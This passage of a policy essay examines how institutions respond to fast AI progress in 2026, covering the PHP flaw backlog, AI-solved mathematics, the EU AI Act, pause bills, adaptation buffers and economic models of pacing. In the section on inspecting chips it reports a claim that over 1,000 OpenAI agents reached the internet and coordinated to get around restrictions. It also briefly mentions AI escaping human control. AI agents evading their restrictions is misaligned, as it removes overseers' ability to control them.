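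The PHP Foundation also has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Between July and late October, the maintainers published 15 security flaws and had to read more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A team that can handle ten reports a month keeps up when nine arrive, but if twelve arrive each month, its backlog grows by two a month. After a year, a new report waits more than two months before anyone opens it. A modest rise in AI-found flaws can therefore cause long delays at a team that was already close to its limit. The maintainers have called their two-year delay an organisational failure and are changing how they escalate difficult problems, but they still need steady funding and more people.

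### Mathematicians and their reviewers

On 2 June 2026 more than 150 professors backed the Leiden Declaration, which urged governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. They pointed out that AI companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do (Geo News, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). Fourteen weeks later OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and the mathematicians' main complaint shifted from companies exaggerating AI's abilities to the effects of AI's success.

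Three days after that announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. They argued that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching the ideas. They said that AI companies treat the solutions as a benchmark and rush to announce them, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that the medallists didn't have time for the wider consultation behind the Leiden text. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

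Credit was already in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing of their research and copying their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their research, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

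Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. He replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. He argued that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it, and that they could work together to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. The rapid shortening of the Riemann proof supports his argument, but that was one very famous theorem, and few people will do the same for hundreds of lesser results.

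The declaration came quickly but has had little visible effect so far. The medallists proposed no rule and no body to enforce one, and 25 days later OpenAI released its 722 papers. The changes that might help are slow. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao and others want more human-centred training and stronger oral examinations, and that Tao fears young mathematicians may lose years of work. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who began one in autumn 2026 under the old assumptions would finish around 2031.

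Universities and journals also depend on unpaid reviewers to check research. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025. If three people each spent six hours on every paper, the 2025 submissions would have needed about 390,000 hours of reviewing, roughly 200 years of full-time work. Most of the growth in submissions came from more people entering the field, who can review as well as write. AI, by contrast, lets each author produce more papers without adding any reviewers. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled between January and July 2026, and the number of people able to judge them cannot have grown that fast.

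Some institutions have adjusted. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review, partly because AI had made them so easy to write. The 2026 AAAI conference, a large AI meeting, added an AI-written review to the human ones. Both changes took only months, but neither gives overloaded experts more time.

### Laws on AI

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal hardly dealt with general-purpose AI, so legislators had to add rules for it during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect that August. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but the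 EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

That is more than six and a half years from proposal to application. On METR's recent trend, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about twelvefold during the 16-month postponement. AI that can complete longer tasks does not automatically need a different law, and a rule against unfair hiring software may work as well for a powerful system as for a weak one. Duties that assume a person is checking each decision are at greater risk, because that assumption becomes less true as people leave AI to work alone for longer.

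American states have moved faster by passing narrower laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms. In September 2025 he signed a narrower one, about nine months after it was introduced, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies could not be sure how long these laws would last.

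Legislators have a reason to hesitate, because AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may write a useless rule into law, but one that waits may leave people exposed. Collingridge's dilemma of control describes much the same choice, but with AI the evidence can also go out of date, because a careful study of one model often appears after a more capable one has replaced it.

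### How 2026 compares with the twentieth century

| Case | Starting point | First response | Time taken | Slower change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice attack | 16 November 2026, experts see the work | 30 November, panel's assessment | 14 days | New encryption across US agencies by 2035 |
| PHP flaws | 11 August 2026, working attack reported | 21 October, repairs released | 71 days | Over half of exposed servers unrepaired on 19 November |
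| AI in mathematics | 8 September 2026, Navier–Stokes solution | 11 September, medallists' declaration | 3 days | Training and rules on credit still to change |
| EU AI Act | April 2021, proposal | February 2025, first bans | 3 years 10 months | Most high-risk duties from December 2027 |

Three of these first responses took days or weeks, while binding rules for the twentieth-century technologies came one to 48 years after the evidence. But those three responses were a repair, an expert opinion and a public letter, not binding rules. People responded in similar ways, and about as quickly, to thalidomide in 1961 and to genetic engineering in 1974.

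The slower changes take about as long as they used to. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the encryption in common use. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and adopted the first in 2024, and the last American deadline for switching is 2035. That is 41 years after Shor's result, almost as long as the United States took to set federal car safety standards after its first conference on street safety. This delay has been easier to defend, since no quantum computer has yet been large enough to break the encryption. The danger now is that AI finds a weakness that allows it to be broken sooner.

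Lawmakers did better by this measure. The EU's first bans applied a little over two years after ChatGPT's release, while most of the twentieth-century rules took longer to follow wide use. But when the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, AI will be very different from what officials had in mind in 2021. By contrast, the lead in petrol was the same chemical in 1973 as in 1923, so the limits still fitted the problem when they came.

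PHP is the clearest case of avoidable harm. The maintainers saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024. If they had settled on a repair then, attackers could not have used the flaw to enter a US government-affiliated network in October 2026. AI did not cause the delay, but it made the delay harmful by turning a vague suspicion into a working attack before a team of 15 had dealt with it.

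## Ways to gain time or adapt faster

On 19 November 2026, 100 days after a security company reported a working attack on PHP, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix. A society that adapts this slowly can try to gain time or to adapt faster. Economists disagree about whether gaining time makes the world safer.

### Slowing AI development

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban some kinds of AI and pause work on others. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. Companies would also have to pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Offenders could go to prison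 for up to 20 years.

Congress has not passed the bill. Its level of support was unclear when the sponsors announced it because they had not released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The first definition is very broad and includes AI that only equals people, so a court could decide that some 2026 models already qualify.

A pause would let governments write rules before the next generation of models arrives. The closest precedent is the biologists' pause on some genetic experiments in 1974. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each made a similar promise to stop or delay development if their models outran their safeguards. Sanders's office complains that none has done much to back up these promises. The office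 is campaigning for a ban, but the promises are weak because each company judges its own safeguards and a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors.

An international agreement could remove that penalty. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would like AI developers worldwide to limit their computing power under a treaty like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In t3n's *KI und Quantencomputer*, she argues that this would give people time to deal with the risks. She also argues that the big companies might agree because they all want AI's benefits without its dangers.

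Someone would have to check that everyone complied. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that nuclear non-proliferation took an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It could be enforced only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make in secret. The nearest equivalent for AI is the specialised chip, because companies train the leading models on enormous numbers of these chips in data centres that are difficult to hide. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), targeted those data centres.

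Chips work as a bottleneck only for the most advanced models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the first model to reach a given ability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Training a model like GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Inspectors could therefore verify a pause on the largest training runs for some time, but to enforce a permanent ban on a particular ability they would have to monitor ever smaller computers.

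Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had reached the internet and were working together to get around its restrictions. Outsiders would probably find such activity harder to spot.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, objects to slowing research at all. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She wants researchers to keep making discoveries but take care over what they disclose. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial stake, but recent events support her argument. OpenAI found the cause of the PHP flaw on the same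 day that Calif reported its attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in current cryptography.

Her argument is strongest against a pause by one company or country, which gains only as much time as its rivals need to catch up. It is weaker against a pause agreed to by everyone who has the most capable models, because others could not easily repeat discoveries that depend on those models.

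### Developing protective technologies first

Governments could also change the order in which technologies arrive without changing the overall pace. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues called this "differential technology development" in 2022. They proposed bringing forward technologies that make a risky technology safer, protect people from its effects, or replace it with something less dangerous.

The switch that stopped a hydrogen bomb from exploding over North Carolina in 1961 made a risky technology safer, and less dangerous chemicals replaced CFCs. The COVID-19 vaccines, which built on decades of earlier research, show the value of having protection ready in advance. Nobody had planned that research as preparation for COVID-19, but a funder who wanted to prepare for the next pandemic would pay for the same kind of work.

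In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) similarly say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

It is hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. CFCs, for example, looked protective for 46 years, until chemists suspected that they destroyed ozone. Other technologies can be protective or dangerous depending on who uses them. An AI system that finds software flaws helps both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Attacks on encryption can also be protective, and Goldwasser welcomes them because they show cryptographers which systems to strengthen.

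The people best able to judge a technology also have reasons not to be frank. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that scientists and private laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little incentive to report what they really believe. The paper proposes a fixed tax on risky research combined with a firm limit on the amount of experimentation, both of which a regulator could apply without knowing what the laboratories know.

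Toner's suggestions for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring of disease, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. A stockpile of masks, for example, would be hard to use as a weapon. Differential development therefore looks most useful for physical protection of this kind, and least useful for software, where the same discovery can help both attackers and defenders.

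### The adaptation buffer

Toner thinks governments cannot stop dangerous abilities from spreading indefinitely, and should concentrate on using the time before they spread. She calls this time an adaptation buffer:

adaptation buffer = date an ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly see it coming

During the buffer, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by predicting the ability earlier.

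The delay before an AI capability spreads is roughly the time the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can then withdraw, take to match the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that this gap was about three months. In October Epoch AI had put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

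Neither figure is long compared with the PHP episode. A three-month buffer would have ended with more than half of the exposed servers still unrepaired. Six or seven months would have been enough time to write the repair and perhaps install it on most servers. Neither would have been enough time to replace the encryption on government computers.

Early warnings can make the buffer much longer than the gap between models. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. A health ministry that acted on the warning would have had well over a year and a half to prepare by December 2026.

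Companies can also give defenders the strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing with partners including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and later expanded it to about 200 organisations, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Within weeks the project had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. That is the best evidence so far that staged access helps defenders, but it doesn't show how many flaws they repaired. The PHP team was already struggling to read the reports it received.

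Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what defenders should do with the time. They see adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure the result and start again. A response can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards:

expected harm = number of harmful uses × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

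A company could defend against fraudulent AI-written emails by hiding staff contact details, training employees to recognise the messages, and planting false documents to mislead thieves. If hiding contact details halved the number of emails that reach staff, training halved the share that succeed, and false documents halved the damage from each success, the expected harm would fall to an eighth. Because no single measure has to work perfectly, this approach is more practical than a ban that one leak could defeat.

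If one round of the cycle takes two years and a new dangerous ability appears every three months, society has to run eight rounds at once. Bernardi and colleagues worry that rapid AI progress could create problems faster than institutions can carry out solutions, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

Attackers may also have the easier task. A commentary on interest.co.nz argues that a defender must protect everything, while an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Software defenders can partly offset this advantage because one repair can protect millions of machines if people install it, but defenders against a new disease have no such shortcut.

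Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also doubts that adaptation would help much against AI systems that escape human control.

### Faster institutions

All of these strategies depend on institutions using the extra time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that institutions have to improve before discovery accelerates, because there will be no time afterwards. They recommend removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and starting work now on new areas of law, such as the rights of digital beings.

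A standing panel of experts can save the weeks it takes to find people and agree on how they will work. Encouragingly, a panel of cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice attack on the day it was published. But Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that cryptographers design their systems expecting that someone will eventually break them. They already had standards to test the attack against and a replacement programme under way. A panel would accomplish less in a field without such preparations.

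Lawmakers can also write rules that expire or change on a schedule. The Montreal Protocol worked well partly because governments had agreed to review it regularly. An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a rule again, but it can remove a useful rule when they fail to act. In July 2023 Congress did not renew the American programme of security inspections at high-risk chemical plants, and inspectors lost the power to check about 3,200 sites. Scheduled reviews that leave the old rule in force until lawmakers replace it avoid this problem, but they also make it easier for outdated rules to survive.

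AI tools could help officials and reviewers do more in the same time. The trials so far give mixed results:

- **Office work.** About 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months in late 2024 and reported saving 26 minutes a day on average. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade, which came out in 2025, found no good evidence that time savings had made its staff more productive.
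- **Public consultations.** In 2025 a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The themes it found closely matched those that human analysts identified.
- **Peer review.** In a randomised trial in late 2024, researchers used AI to comment on more than 20,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 per cent revised their reviews, which became about 80 words longer and, according to judges who did not know which version was which, more informative.

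The ICLR trial is the most rigorous of these, and it made reviews better but not faster. Reviewers who took the advice probably spent more time on each paper. Consult more clearly saved time, but it sorted opinions, which is much easier than deciding whether a drug is safe. None of the trials tested whether a regulator could make good decisions several times as fast.

Heavier use of AI could bring its own problems. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that AI reviewers may favour proposals that resemble past work, which would discourage the unusual ideas that lead to breakthroughs. Bernardi and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control of decisions. As AI produces more work than people can check, officials come to rely on AI auditors as well, until nobody can oversee the work or the auditors. An agency can reduce this risk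 by leaving final decisions to people, but this limits how fast it can work.

### When slower adoption is better

Economists have tried to work out whether a society should want to go slower at all. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that raises growth but may later prove disastrous. Nobody knows at first whether it will. Every quiet year is mildly reassuring, so people can learn by waiting. A sector of the economy should adopt the technology when:

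gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × total future loss

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The estimated risk falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40 years.

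If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, the rule implies that the safest sector should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43. If growth rises to 3.8 per cent, the safest sector should switch after about nine years, but the most dangerous should wait nearly 60. Dangerous sectors should wait longer when growth is faster because the damage grows along with the technology's power. If future losses are discounted at 4 per cent a year, a permanent annual loss is worth about 71 times its first year's value at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 times at 3.8 per cent.

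The dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The method works only when growth is below the discount rate, so it cannot handle the growth of 10 per cent or more that some people expect from AI. The case for waiting depends on three assumptions: that some harm is irreversible, that damage grows with the technology's power, and that people learn about the danger over time even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Relaxing any of them weakens the case. For example, if the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

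The third assumption is the most doubtful for AI, since people often discover how a system fails only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both use and waiting. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and rises as evidence of safety accumulates. The paper proves that, in its model, this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows or wants, and that it is the only such rule a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. But the regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and stop a company that exceeds the cap, so the rule depends on the same inspections as a pause.

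### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a very different conclusion about risks that could end civilisation. They start with a world in which each level of technology carries some yearly risk:

total risk = sum over all technology levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

When progress is faster, a society spends fewer years at each level of technology. Suppose it faces a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year until it invents a way to end the danger. If that takes 80 years, its chance of avoiding war is about 45 per cent. If it progresses twice as fast and takes 40 years, its chance is about 67 per cent. If the danger never ends, war is certain eventually, however fast the society progresses.

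Richer societies may also spend more on safety, because an extra television matters less to them and their future is worth more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk could then rise at first and later fall as technology advances. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Their result depends on the assumption that safety improves as technology advances, not simply as time passes. In their own counterexample, protective policies improve at a fixed pace over the years, while each new technology makes the world more dangerous. Civilisation may then survive if technology advances slowly enough to keep total risk finite, but if it advances too fast, total risk grows without limit and disaster becomes certain.

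They also assume that every technology speeds up equally. AI has sped up mathematics and the discovery of software flaws far more than medicine, so protection in one field may lag behind danger in another.

The risk may also come from developing a technology, as in a dangerous experiment, rather than from living with it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if doing twice as many experiments a year more than doubles the yearly risk, faster growth makes the world more dangerous, according to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). That could easily happen if the same few safety experts had to supervise all the experiments.

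The dispute therefore depends on how much of society's protection develops on a fixed schedule, however fast technology improves. Some of it clearly does. A child takes about as long to grow up as in 1925, and American agencies have until 2035 to replace their encryption. Other protection improves with technology, as when AI finds a software flaw and drafts the repair. Faster progress makes the world safer from dangers that better technology can remove, but more exposed to those that take years of training, building or negotiation to address.
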